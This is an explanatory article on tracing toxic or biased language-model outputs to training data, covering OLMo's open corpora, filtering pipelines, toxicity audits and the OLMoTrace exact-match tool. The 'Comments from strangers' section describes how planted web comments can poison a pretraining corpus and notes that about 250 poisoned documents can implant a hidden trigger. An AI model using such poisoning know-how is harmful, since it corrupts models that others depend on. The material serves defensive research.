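# Tracing harmful language model outputs to training data with OLMo and other open-data models

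## What open-data models publish and what it means to trace an output

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Developers train it on other text, mostly from public web pages, some of which is insulting, threatening or unfair, and models sometimes produce similar language. Tracing a harmful output means finding which parts of the training text, if any in particular, it came from. Outsiders cannot attempt this for the best-known commercial models because the companies keep the training text secret. A few research groups publish theirs along with the model. The main one is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that makes the OLMo models.

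### How a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model's parameters are the millions or billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. Training goes through a body of text, called the corpus, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. To generate text, software randomly picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

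The model does not look anything up in the corpus when it generates text. A web page influences the output only through small changes to parameters that billions of other pages also changed, so tracing is hard even for someone with every page on disk. Because each output is sampled at random, the same prompt can produce an insult on one try and a harmless sentence on the next.

Developers train language models in stages. They first pretrain the model on trillions of tokens of mostly web text. Mid-training continues on a much smaller selection, often heavy in mathematics, code and question-answer pairs. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is a poor assistant until post-training improves it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable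 and the rejected one less probable. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. A researcher can compare a series of checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared, and so rule out text used later in training as its cause.

### Open weights and open data

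Nathan Lambert, a former Ai2 researcher, makes the usual distinction in *Open Language Models* (2026). He uses "open weights" for models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. People have long disputed what "open source" means in software, so "open-data model" or "fully open model" is a clearer term for the second kind. These releases usually include intermediate checkpoints too.

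Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen and measure how often it insults people, but they can't search the text it was trained on. *OLMo* (2024), the paper that introduced Ai2's first model, criticizes developers for often withholding pretraining data even when they released the weights, and for documenting it too thinly for anyone to reproduce or fully understand the work. Openness comes in degrees. Lambert's example is NVIDIA's Nemotron, which comes with a good amount of its data but not all of it.

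### What Olmo 3 contains

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In its announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promised the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of code needed to make the model. The technical report, also titled *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), lists these components.

The pretraining text causes the most confusion, because Ai2 published it in two versions. The pool is everything left after cleaning, which is 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents. The mix, Dolma 3 Mix, is the 5.93 trillion tokens that Ai2 sampled from that pool to train the model. The name "Dolma 3" adds to the confusion. Ai2 (2025) used it for the mix in its December newsletter, but elsewhere it also refers to the pool and, in longer forms, to the sets for later stages.

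The distinction between the pool and the mix matters for tracing because a search of the pool can turn up a page that the model never trained on. The pool holds 9.67 billion web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the mix holds 3.15 billion, so at least two thirds of the pool's web pages went unused. Ai2 scored pages for quality, left out low scorers and repeated high scorers up to seven times. It also repeated some specialist sources, such as mathematical web pages, which grew from 34 billion tokens in the pool to 152 billion in the mix. Counting a phrase in the pool can therefore overstate or understate how often it appeared in training.

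The published mix may not exactly match what each model was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues describe it as a reconstruction of what their training runs sampled. They also report that the 32-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, slightly less than the full mix, so some of the published text may have been used to train only the smaller model.

Web pages make up 76% of the mix by tokens, and academic PDFs make up 14%. Most of the rest is code, with some mathematics and a very small amount of Wikipedia. Ai2 kept only English web pages from crawls up to the end of 2024 and filtered out, among other things, pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites.

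Mid-training used the Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, 100 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 2.19 trillion. More than half of these tokens are labeled "synthetic", which mostly means that another model wrote them. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and a Qwen model rewrote mathematical web pages. The mix also contains reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. This limits tracing, because a researcher who traces an Olmo 3 behavior to one of these documents has reached the output of another model, often one whose training data is not public. The mix also includes chat-style instruction data, so the Olmo 3 base model has been trained on some assistant-style responses before post-training begins.

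A further training stage, on the Dolma 3 Longmino Mix, teaches the model to handle long documents of up to about 65,000 tokens. This stage used 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the larger one.

Ai2 calls the post-training data Dolci. It has separate parts for the variants of Olmo 3: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which is trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Think and Instruct each have an SFT set, a DPO set and a reinforcement learning set. The SFT and DPO sets contain answers that a researcher can read and search. The reinforcement learning sets contain prompts, and the model writes its own answers to them, so a phrase that became common at that stage may have no source text.

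The release also includes the intermediate checkpoints, the training and data-processing code, and the training logs. People with less hardware can use sample mixes of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training. The package seems to be as complete as Ai2 claims, at least for these two stages. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch through both stages to test their own chips and software. Their copy matched Ai2's on held-out measures.

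### Other families with public data

Olmo 3 is one of about ten model families that a researcher could use for tracing, though not all for the same purpose. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, came in three sizes, and its technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), counts thousands of intermediate checkpoints. The pretraining mix has 3.9 trillion tokens according to Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B*, and the largest model trained on up to 6 trillion according to Ai2's *OLMo 2*, so that model must have trained on much of the text more than once.

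Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five small base models, released on 30 November 2026 and all built with the same recipe. Ai2 intended them to succeed Pythia, the 2023 suite from the research group EleutherAI that researchers used for much of the early work on memorization.

Marin, an open project backed by the nonprofit Open Athena, has instead been moving towards larger models. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) announced Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active for any one token. A month earlier, in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, Wojdyla (2026) described a training run for a model with 535 billion parameters.

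In the table, M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion.

| Family and maker | Parameters | Training text | Checkpoints | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (Ai2) | 7B, 13B, 32B | OLMo-Mix-1124, 3.9T tokens, plus a mid-training mix | Thousands | Public, from Ai2's Tülu 3 project |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | 7B, 32B | Dolma 3 Mix, 5.93T tokens, plus mid-training and long-context mixes | Public for every stage | Dolci |
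| Olmicro (Ai2) | 275M to 2.7B | 423B to 5.07T tokens by model size, plus 200B in later stages | 1,707 across the suite | None (base models) |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 70M to 12B | The Pile, about 300B tokens | 154 per model | None (base models) |
| Apertus (Swiss AI) | 8B, 70B | About 15T tokens in many languages | Public | Public SFT data |
| Comma (Common Pile project) | 7B | Common Pile, openly licensed text | Separate models for 1T and 2T tokens | None (base models) |
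| Marin (Open Athena) | 8B, 32B, 67B | 10T tokens for the 67B model | Public | Public for the 67B model |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 3B | 11.2T tokens from public datasets | Public | Public SFT and DPO data |
| K2-V2 (LLM360) | 70B | TxT360 web text, plus later mixes | Public | Public SFT data |
| Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) | Up to 180B | Partly public: about 600B tokens of its web corpus | Mainly finished models | Little |
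| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | Many sizes | Partly public | Mainly finished models | Partly public |

In the two partly open families, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that a passage was absent from the training data, because the passage may be in the part the developer withheld. Pythia's corpus is small enough for an academic group to run compute-intensive methods on it, but the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The Pythia models also had no post-training. Findings on them may not carry over to the assistants people use now, which is a reason to want newer models with equally open data.

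### Where the OLMo programme stands

Much of that supply depends on Ai2. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026, and Microsoft soon hired him and Hanna Hajishirzi, a co-lead of OLMo, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. People who knew the institute's finances told GeekWire that its main funder was replacing the yearly budget with a proposal-based process, and that they expected future money to favour applications over open foundation models. By May, at least ten people had left Ai2 for Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, had already said that extreme-scale model work was "really hard" to do inside a nonprofit.

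Lambert also left. In *Farewell Ai2*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote about a coming "rebuild" and judged that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been and falling further behind.

Ai2 answered that its mission had not changed, and pointed to a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million project supported by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. In October it released new training software designed for models with close to a trillion parameters or more. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) called the software one of the core systems behind "the next generation of Olmo". Olmicro followed in November, so Ai2 is still training models from scratch and publishing the data, at small scale. Neither release is a successor to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The software suggests that Ai2 intends to build one, but the funding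 news gives some reason to doubt that it will.

### Toxicity and bias

"Harmful output" covers many things. Most tracing work concerns toxicity or bias, which behave quite differently under investigation.

Toxicity is rude, hateful or threatening language. Researchers need a rule they can apply to millions of texts, so in practice they count a text as toxic if a stated classifier (a program that scores text) gives it a score above a stated threshold. A different classifier or threshold would count a different set of outputs as toxic, so a percentage of toxic text means little unless both are stated.

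Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups, or a consistent lean on contested questions. Showing it takes many outputs, whereas a single sentence can be toxic. One story in which the nurse is a woman is unremarkable, but 98 out of 100 is a pattern to explain, even though every story may be polite and score near zero on any toxicity classifier. A researcher tracing a toxic output can therefore look for a particular string of words. A researcher tracing bias has to explain a frequency, which may not resemble any single passage in the corpus.

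### Three questions about one sentence

Suppose someone asks a model to describe a typical librarian, and it writes, "Librarians are shy people who would rather be with books than with other people." This is a mild stereotype and isn't toxic. People who ask where it came from can mean at least three things.

**Where does this text occur in the corpus?** Search can answer this question. Ai2's OLMoTrace searches the training text of Ai2's models for verbatim matches, which are runs of tokens in the output that also occur unchanged in the corpus. If "would rather be with books" turns up on forty pages, anyone can check that it does. But some of those may be pages where librarians complain about the cliché, and the model might have written the same sentence without any of them. Even if the search found nothing, the corpus could still be the source, because a model can assemble the sentence from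 many pages that express the idea in other words.

**What in the corpus goes along with this behaviour?** This question concerns a pattern across many outputs. A researcher might collect a thousand of the model's descriptions each of librarians, plumbers, surgeons and so on, and count how often it calls each of them shy. The researcher would then count how often "shy" and its synonyms appear near each profession in the corpus. If the professions that rank high on one count also rank high on the other, the model's habit correlates with the text. This doesn't show that the text about librarians produced the habit. The counts would also rise together if the corpus mostly presented librarians as women and the model had learned to associate women with shyness from pages that never mention a library.

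**Which documents caused it?** This asks about something that didn't happen, namely what the model would have written had certain documents been missing. Let $D$ be the corpus, $S$ some set of documents in it, and $\theta(D)$ the parameters that training on $D$ produces. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, the effect of $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = \log p_{\theta(D)}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta(D \setminus S)}(y \mid x),$$

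where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the output and $D \setminus S$ is the corpus without $S$. If $\Delta(S)$ is positive, those documents made the librarian sentence more probable. Training involves chance (the starting parameters are random, and so is the order of the text), so a careful experimenter would compare averages over several runs.

Under this definition, a group of documents can cause an output that no single document caused, which is easy to miss when people talk about "the source." Suppose the forty pages all teach the model much the same thing. Removing any one of them has an effect close to zero because the other thirty-nine remain, but removing all forty may make the sentence far less likely. $S$ can also have a large effect if it contains no librarians at all, only novels full of shy, bookish people.

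Measuring $\Delta(S)$ means training the model again without $S$. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. Repeating that for each of forty web pages is impractical, let alone for three billion. Researchers instead retrain much smaller models, remove text in large groups, or estimate the effect from the existing model's gradients, the quantities that determine which way training moves each parameter.

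## Toxic and biased text in the training corpora, and what filters leave behind

Researchers have to know what a corpus contains before they can remove harmful documents from it or attribute an output to them. Most of the text comes from the web and goes through many filters before it enters the corpus. Developers designed most of those filters to catch spam and gibberish, so they can miss hateful text that is neither.

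### From web page to corpus

A page on a cooking blog might have twenty reader comments below the recipe, one of which insults people of a certain nationality. Ettinger and colleagues describe the steps that would determine whether a page like this ends up in Dolma 3, and they include counts.

A web page can enter the training corpus only if Common Crawl saved it. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl crawls, the oldest from mid-2013. A program called Resiliparse then extracted the readable text from each page's code. Reader comments are usually plain text within the page, so they are often extracted too.

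The next rules mostly concerned form. The blocklist of spam and adult sites removed only 0.9% of the documents, while limits on length removed 40% and limits on symbols 22%. *FLUX* (2026) reports that a similar blocklist in another pipeline removed 0.26% of the tokens in a sample from one 2025 crawl. Other rules removed lines such as "items in cart" and repetitive pages. A classifier kept only pages that looked English, and a last check dropped pages with too many sentences that were heavy in capitals or matched unwanted patterns. After these steps, 38.7 billion documents remained. The cooking page would probably pass, since the insult is short, in English and correctly punctuated.

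Other pipelines use similar rules and also discard a lot of text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran raw Common Crawl pages through the filtering steps for two other public corpora. Of the pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived the steps for Hugging Face's FineWeb and 46.8% survived those for Google's older C4. The tests also included documents that researchers had deliberately poisoned. Rules about the form of a text can separate tidy text from untidy text but don't detect harm, and the poisoned documents passed one common set of these rules more often than the clean originals did.

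Deduplication affects any count of text in the corpus. Ai2 first removed exact copies of documents, which cut the number of documents from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion, then near-copies, which left 9.8 billion, and finally repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words). These steps would remove most copies of a long rant pasted onto a thousand websites, but would keep every copy of a short slogan that appears on a thousand otherwise different pages.

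Two classifiers then sorted the remaining pages. One assigned each page to one of 24 topics, and the other scored its quality. The quality classifier was trained with question-and-answer posts and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. Within each topic, Ai2 dropped the lowest-scoring 40% and repeated the highest-scoring pages. Ai2 would therefore rank the cooking page only against other pages about food, and if it scored well, the model would train on the page and its insult several times.

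Ai2 also ranks pornographic pages against each other, because "Adult Content" is one of the 24 topics. In Ai2's test, the topic classifier recognized only 57.5% of adult pages and assigned the rest to other topics. To decide how much of each topic to use, Ai2 trained many small models on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would score best on question answering, mathematics and code. Toxic text counted against a mixture only if it lowered those scores.

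### What Ai2 dropped after the first Dolma

The first version of Dolma, the corpus for the first OLMo models, was filtered for toxic text. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024) describes two small classifiers trained on the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, a public set of forum comments with labels such as "threat", "insult" and "identity hate". One classifier looked for hate and the other for obscene comments, which the paper calls "NSFW". Both scored every sentence from 0 to 1, and the filter deleted any that scored above 0.4. On a cooking page that contained an insult, this would probably have deleted the insult and left the recipe.

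In a trial, the 0.4 threshold removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. A threshold of 0.0004, which deletes even faintly suspicious text, removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. The stricter threshold gave slightly better models on general benchmarks, but it would have left too little text, so the team kept 0.4. They wrote that future versions of the corpus would start from more crawls and filter more strictly.

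Dolma 3 did start from more crawls. But Ettinger and colleagues list no toxicity classifier at all among the steps for web pages.

| Step for web pages | First Dolma | Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Crawls | 25 | 104 |
| Rules about form | Yes | Yes |
| Trained quality classifier | No | Yes, with pages ranked inside each topic |
| Toxicity classifiers | Hate and NSFW, sentence by sentence | None listed |
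| Personal information | Masks email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses | None listed (academic PDFs only) |
| Deduplication | By address, document and paragraph | By document, near-copy and long passage |
| Repetition of good pages | Left to whoever trains the model | Up to seven times |

In the Dolma 3 pretraining mix, Ai2 also dropped the separate Reddit component, which probably needed the filter more than most sources. The first Dolma contained about 80 billion tokens of Reddit posts, even after the team excluded 26,123 banned or adult forums.

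The new quality classifier may remove some of the text that the old filter caught, since an angry rant doesn't look much like a chatbot's answer, but it is unlikely to remove all of it. When Soldaini and colleagues compared the filters in the first Dolma, they found that the quality rules and the toxicity classifiers mostly removed different text. That finding is only suggestive here, because the quality filters were rules rather than a trained classifier. Some other developers kept the toxicity step. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduced the corpus behind the Comma models, describes filtering that corpus with Dolma's pair of Jigsaw classifiers.

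### Counting harmful text

The simplest way to find toxic text is with a word list. C4 excludes every page that contains any word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. A list is fast and anyone can inspect it, but this one includes "sex", so the filter removes a page of medical advice that uses the word even once. *From Data to Device* (2026), which is about a small German-first model, describes a milder filter that removes a page only when profane words make up a large enough share of it.

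A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labeled. The amount of text it counts as toxic depends heavily on the threshold. In the Dolma trial, the same classifiers would give a toxic share of about 6% at one threshold and about a third at the other.

More recently, researchers have given a large language model written definitions of harm and asked it to label each page. This costs far more per page, but the model can take context into account. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o this way on three million pages, a million each from raw Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. It separated toxic pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, which only discuss it, such as a history of riots or advice on preventing suicide.

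| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| – sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| – self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| – illegal activity | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| – ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| – hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, all kinds | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

"Toxic" here covers much more than rude, hateful or threatening language. The row closest to that meaning is hate and violence, which makes up two or three pages in a thousand. Filtering doesn't seem to have reduced that share. C4 and FineWeb have much less pornography than the raw crawl, but slightly higher shares of hate. Mendu and colleagues found that the two filtered corpora contain fewer shopping pages and more pages about news, health, law and society, so arguments about people can make up a larger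 share of the text.

These figures aren't comparable with the 5.5% to 7.3% from the first Dolma, because that range is a share of text, not pages, and comes from classifiers trained on rude forum comments. Audits that use different tools rarely measure the same thing. An earlier audit, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), examined both toxic language and the sentiment of text that mentions demographic groups.

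Nobody seems to have published a toxicity rate for Dolma 3, although the text is public and anyone with the budget could measure one. If hate and violence were as common there as in FineWeb, at 0.3% of pages, more than nine million of the mix's 3.15 billion web pages would contain them. This is only a guess, because the two pipelines differ.

### What the counts get wrong

Mendu and colleagues checked GPT-4o against 491 pages that two experts had labeled. GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages (its recall), and 87% of the pages it labeled toxic were toxic (its precision). Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google, found only 51% of the toxic pages at a threshold of 0.4. GPT-4o did worse on hate and violence, with a recall of 61% and a precision of 73%, largely because it confused pages that report a hateful statement with pages that endorse one. Since the filtered corpora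 contain more news, this error may account for part of their higher share of hate.

The results also depend on the model used to label pages. With the same instructions, Google's Gemma 2 27B found 23% of the toxic pages, and a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. The comparison is a little unfair because Mendu and colleagues had tuned the instructions for GPT-4o, but an audit that used Gemma would still have reported far fewer toxic pages.

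GPT-4o is too expensive to run on billions of pages, so the same team trained a small model, HarmFormer, to imitate it. HarmFormer found 81% of the pages that GPT-4o had labeled toxic, but only 44% of those labeled toxic for hate and violence. Filtering with HarmFormer would therefore leave more than half of the toxic hate and violence pages in the corpus.

Filters also remove text that they should keep. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined what C4's word list had removed and concluded that it disproportionately removed pages that mention minority identities and pages in non-white dialects of English. This happens because a word list can't distinguish a slur used as an insult from the same word used among friends in the group it targets, or a sexual boast from an article on gay men's health.

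Trained classifiers can inherit the same problem from the people who labeled their examples. Soldaini and colleagues tested for this by running their toxicity classifier on Reddit forums for particular countries. The share of comments flagged as toxic differed by less than five percentage points between any two countries, which they took as a sign of little or no bias. The test is fairly weak because it assumes that people in every forum are equally rude, and because a comparison between countries could easily miss a bias against a minority dialect within one of them.

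Some harmful text contains no harsh words. The sentence about shy librarians would pass every filter described so far, and so would the same sentence about an ethnic group. A pattern like the one in the nurse stories is even harder to catch with a filter that checks one story at a time, because no single story is objectionable. Filtering can also add to the bias. If a filter removes many pages that gay people wrote about their own lives, a larger share of the remaining text about them comes from other people.

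### When toxic documents are rare

When toxic documents are rare, even an accurate filter can remove far more harmless documents than toxic ones. In a hypothetical corpus of 1.26 billion documents, 0.1%, or 1.26 million, are toxic. A filter that catches 90% of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would remove about 1.13 million toxic documents and leave 126,000 behind. It would also remove 12.6 million harmless documents, which is about 92% of everything it removed.

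In general, if $\pi$ is the toxic share of the corpus, $r$ the filter's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, the harmless share of what it removes is

$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If 4% of the documents were toxic, the same filter would do much better, and only 21% of what it removed would be harmless.

The same arithmetic distorts audits. The filter in the example flags 1.09% of the corpus, so an auditor who took its flags at face value would report eleven times the true rate. If $q$ is the share that it flags, the auditor can correct for the errors with

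$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f},$$

but only by knowing $f$ very precisely. An auditor who believed that $f$ was 0.9% when it was really 1% would get 0.21%, about double the true figure.

About a third of the pages in the experts' test set were toxic, so GPT-4o's 87% precision there doesn't carry over to the web, where toxic pages are much rarer. The test results imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged around 6% of the harmless pages (assuming that few pages were toxic in two ways at once). It must have done better on ordinary pages, or it would have flagged far more than 2.1% of C4. This is plausible because Mendu and colleagues picked most of the test pages for being close to harmful topics. But the test can't measure how much better GPT-4o did on ordinary pages. If it wrongly flagged just 0.2% of harmless pages for hate or violence, those mistakes would make up most of the 0.3% it reported for FineWeb.

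The 126,000 toxic documents that the filter missed are hard to find when tracing an output, because running the same classifier over the finished corpus won't detect them. A researcher needs a different classifier, or a search that starts from the model's output.

### Comments from strangers

Another problem, as with the insult under the recipe, is that the owner of a page often didn't write all of it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that a stranger plants in a comment section would reach a training corpus. They were concerned that someone could post comments in bulk to influence future language models, as propagandists already do to influence people.

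They posted nothing on real websites. Instead they took saved pages from a recent Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments in their own copies with test messages, and ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps of Dolma 3. About 3.4% of the roughly 182,000 pages they scanned had a comment section. Text extraction kept the test message in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages then passed all the filters. Multiplying the three gives the share of crawled pages that could carry a planted comment into the corpus:

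$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

That is 0.13%, a small share that could still matter. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. They also cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, whatever its size.

The comparison with Wikipedia is somewhat loose. The 0.13% figure assumes that the propagandist comments on every page with a comment section, including those where a moderator or spam filter would block the comment. But it is a share of pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents that remain afterwards. Filtering removes most pages, so a propagandist who reached every comment section would end up with more than 0.13% of the corpus.

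The planted text had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with test messages. Advertisements turned out not to work for planting text, because Common Crawl saves a page's code before the ads load.

Graf and colleagues blame current pipelines for mostly judging a page as a whole, without separating what its owner wrote from what visitors added. The sentence-by-sentence filter in the first Dolma might have caught an abusive comment, but it would not have caught their test messages, which politely recommended one company over another. The researchers suggest that developers remove comments before filtering or filter them separately, and treat a page with suspicion if new comments appear on it between crawls. Website owners could help by requiring people to log in before they post.

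The estimate applies to Dolma 3's pipeline, and another developer's filters might let through more or less. But web text in general often mixes the writing of several people, so a researcher who traces an insult to a cooking blog still has to check whether the blogger wrote it.

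## Finding source text by exact match

The simplest way to trace an output is to look for its words in the corpus. Reading trillions of tokens for every search would take too long, so search tools sort the text beforehand, much as dictionaries list words alphabetically.

### How a sorted corpus works

Suppose the whole corpus is the eleven words "librarians like books and librarians like quiet and cats like quiet". A suffix is everything from one of these words to the end, so the corpus has eleven suffixes. The table lists them in alphabetical order, with the position of the word where each one starts. The column of positions, read from top to bottom, is the suffix array.

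| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | and cats like quiet |
| 2 | 4 | and librarians like quiet and cats like quiet |
| 3 | 3 | books and librarians like quiet and cats like quiet |
| 4 | 9 | cats like quiet |
| 5 | 1 | librarians like books and librarians like quiet… |
| 6 | 5 | librarians like quiet and cats like quiet |
| 7 | 2 | like books and librarians like quiet… |
| 8 | 10 | like quiet |
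| 9 | 6 | like quiet and cats like quiet |
| 10 | 11 | quiet |
| 11 | 7 | quiet and cats like quiet |

Every phrase in the corpus is the beginning of at least one suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. Only rows 8 and 9 begin with "like quiet", so the phrase occurs twice, at words 10 and 6. To find those rows, a computer compares the phrase with the middle row, row 6. "Like quiet" comes later in the alphabet than "librarians like quiet", so the computer rules out rows 1 to 6 and compares the phrase with the middle of the remaining rows. Each comparison halves the number of rows left to search, so about forty are enough for a trillion tokens.

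Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such indexes in *Infini-gram* for real training corpora, including the Pile and the first version of Dolma. Their index stores the text once, at two bytes per token, plus a five-byte pointer for each token. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index was 10 terabytes and took about two days to build on one large machine. Counting a phrase's occurrences then took less than 20 milliseconds on average, even for phrases a thousand tokens long.

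### Finding the longest match with one search

Counting how often a given phrase appears in the training data is easy. Tracing is harder because it starts from a whole response, and a 450-token response contains about 100,000 spans that might match the data. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) needs only one search per token of the response.

Suppose a model trained on the toy corpus writes "cats like books and librarians". OLMoTrace searches for all five words with a FIND query. The corpus doesn't contain this phrase, but the query still finds where it would go in the table, between row 3 ("books and librarians…") and row 4 ("cats like quiet"). Row 3 shares no opening words with the response and row 4 shares two, so the longest match starting at "cats" is "cats like".

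Checking the two neighbours is always enough. Suppose the longest match has $k$ tokens. All corpus suffixes that begin with those $k$ tokens form one unbroken block of the table. The response begins with them too, so its place is inside that block or at its edge, and at least one of its neighbours belongs to the block.

The tool then repeats this search from each later word of the response. From "like", it finds "like books and librarians". From "books", "and" and "librarians", it finds only parts of that match, so it drops those results. It keeps "cats like" and "like books and librarians", which are maximal because neither is part of a longer match.

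The searches don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. Reading from disk takes most of the time. Liu and colleagues estimate 960 disk reads for each token in the response: 40 comparisons with two reads each, in each of the 12 pieces of the index.

### OLMoTrace's five steps

OLMoTrace is part of the Ai2 Playground, a website where anyone can chat with Ai2's models. A button under each response highlights parts of the response and lists training documents that contain them. The tool works in five steps.

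1. It finds the maximal matching spans. A span can't continue past a full stop or line break, and can't begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the spans with the lowest *span unigram probability*, which is the product of the frequencies of the span's tokens in the training data. Long spans and spans with rare tokens have low values. The number of spans it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, rounded up, so for a response of 458 tokens it keeps 23.
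3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, picking at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and merges snippets from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt together with the model's response.

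The highlights can make a match look shorter or longer than it is. No span continues past a full stop, so a paragraph that the model copied whole shows up as separate sentences. In the toy example, "cats like" and "like books and librarians" share a word, so if both pass the filter, the tool merges them and highlights the whole response, even though that sentence is nowhere in the corpus. A user has to open the documents to see how much of a highlight each one contains.

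For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training. (Ai2 gives 3.9 trillion for the pretraining mix. The index count is probably higher because it uses Meta's Llama 2 tokenizer, which may split the same text into more tokens.) Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations from internal use at Ai2. The responses averaged 458 tokens, and these steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

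The team also had GPT-4o rate each document's relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document listed averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. If a score of 2 or 3 counts as relevant, 63% of the first documents were relevant. The ratings also helped the team choose settings. For example, switching from keeping the longest spans to selecting spans by unigram probability raised the share of relevant first documents from 57% to 64%.

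A human expert rated an early version of the tool at 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. GPT-4o rated the same version at 1.73 and 1.28, and the two sets of ratings mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.73). No human rated the final version. The team also seems to have tuned and scored the tool on the same 98 conversations, which may have raised the final scores a little. A more important limitation for tracing is that the ratings only measure relevance to the topic, and a page on the right topic may have had no effect on the response.

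### Matches by chance

A corpus of this size contains a huge number of phrases, so some matches are coincidences. Suppose each token appeared at random, with its overall frequency and regardless of its neighbours. A span of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ with frequencies $f(t_i)$ would then start at any given place in the corpus with probability

$$p = f(t_1) \times f(t_2) \times \cdots \times f(t_n),$$

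which is the span unigram probability. In a corpus of $N$ tokens, the span would occur about $Np$ times. Four tokens that each make up a thousandth of the text have $p = 10^{-12}$, so in OLMo 2's training data the expected number is

$$Np = 4.6 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{-12} = 4.6.$$

The span would then have about a 99% chance of occurring at least once. Ten such tokens would have $p = 10^{-30}$, making a chance match practically impossible.

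Real language is much more repetitive than this, so ordinary text matches at greater lengths. In the infini-gram paper, Liu and colleagues compared human-written documents held out from the Pile with 360 billion tokens of its training text, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the held-out ones. For a typical token in the held-out text, the six tokens before it occurred together somewhere in the training text, though the people who wrote the held-out text were presumably not copying from the Pile. OLMo 2's training data is about thirteen times larger, so a match of six or seven tokens there is no sign that the model copied anything.

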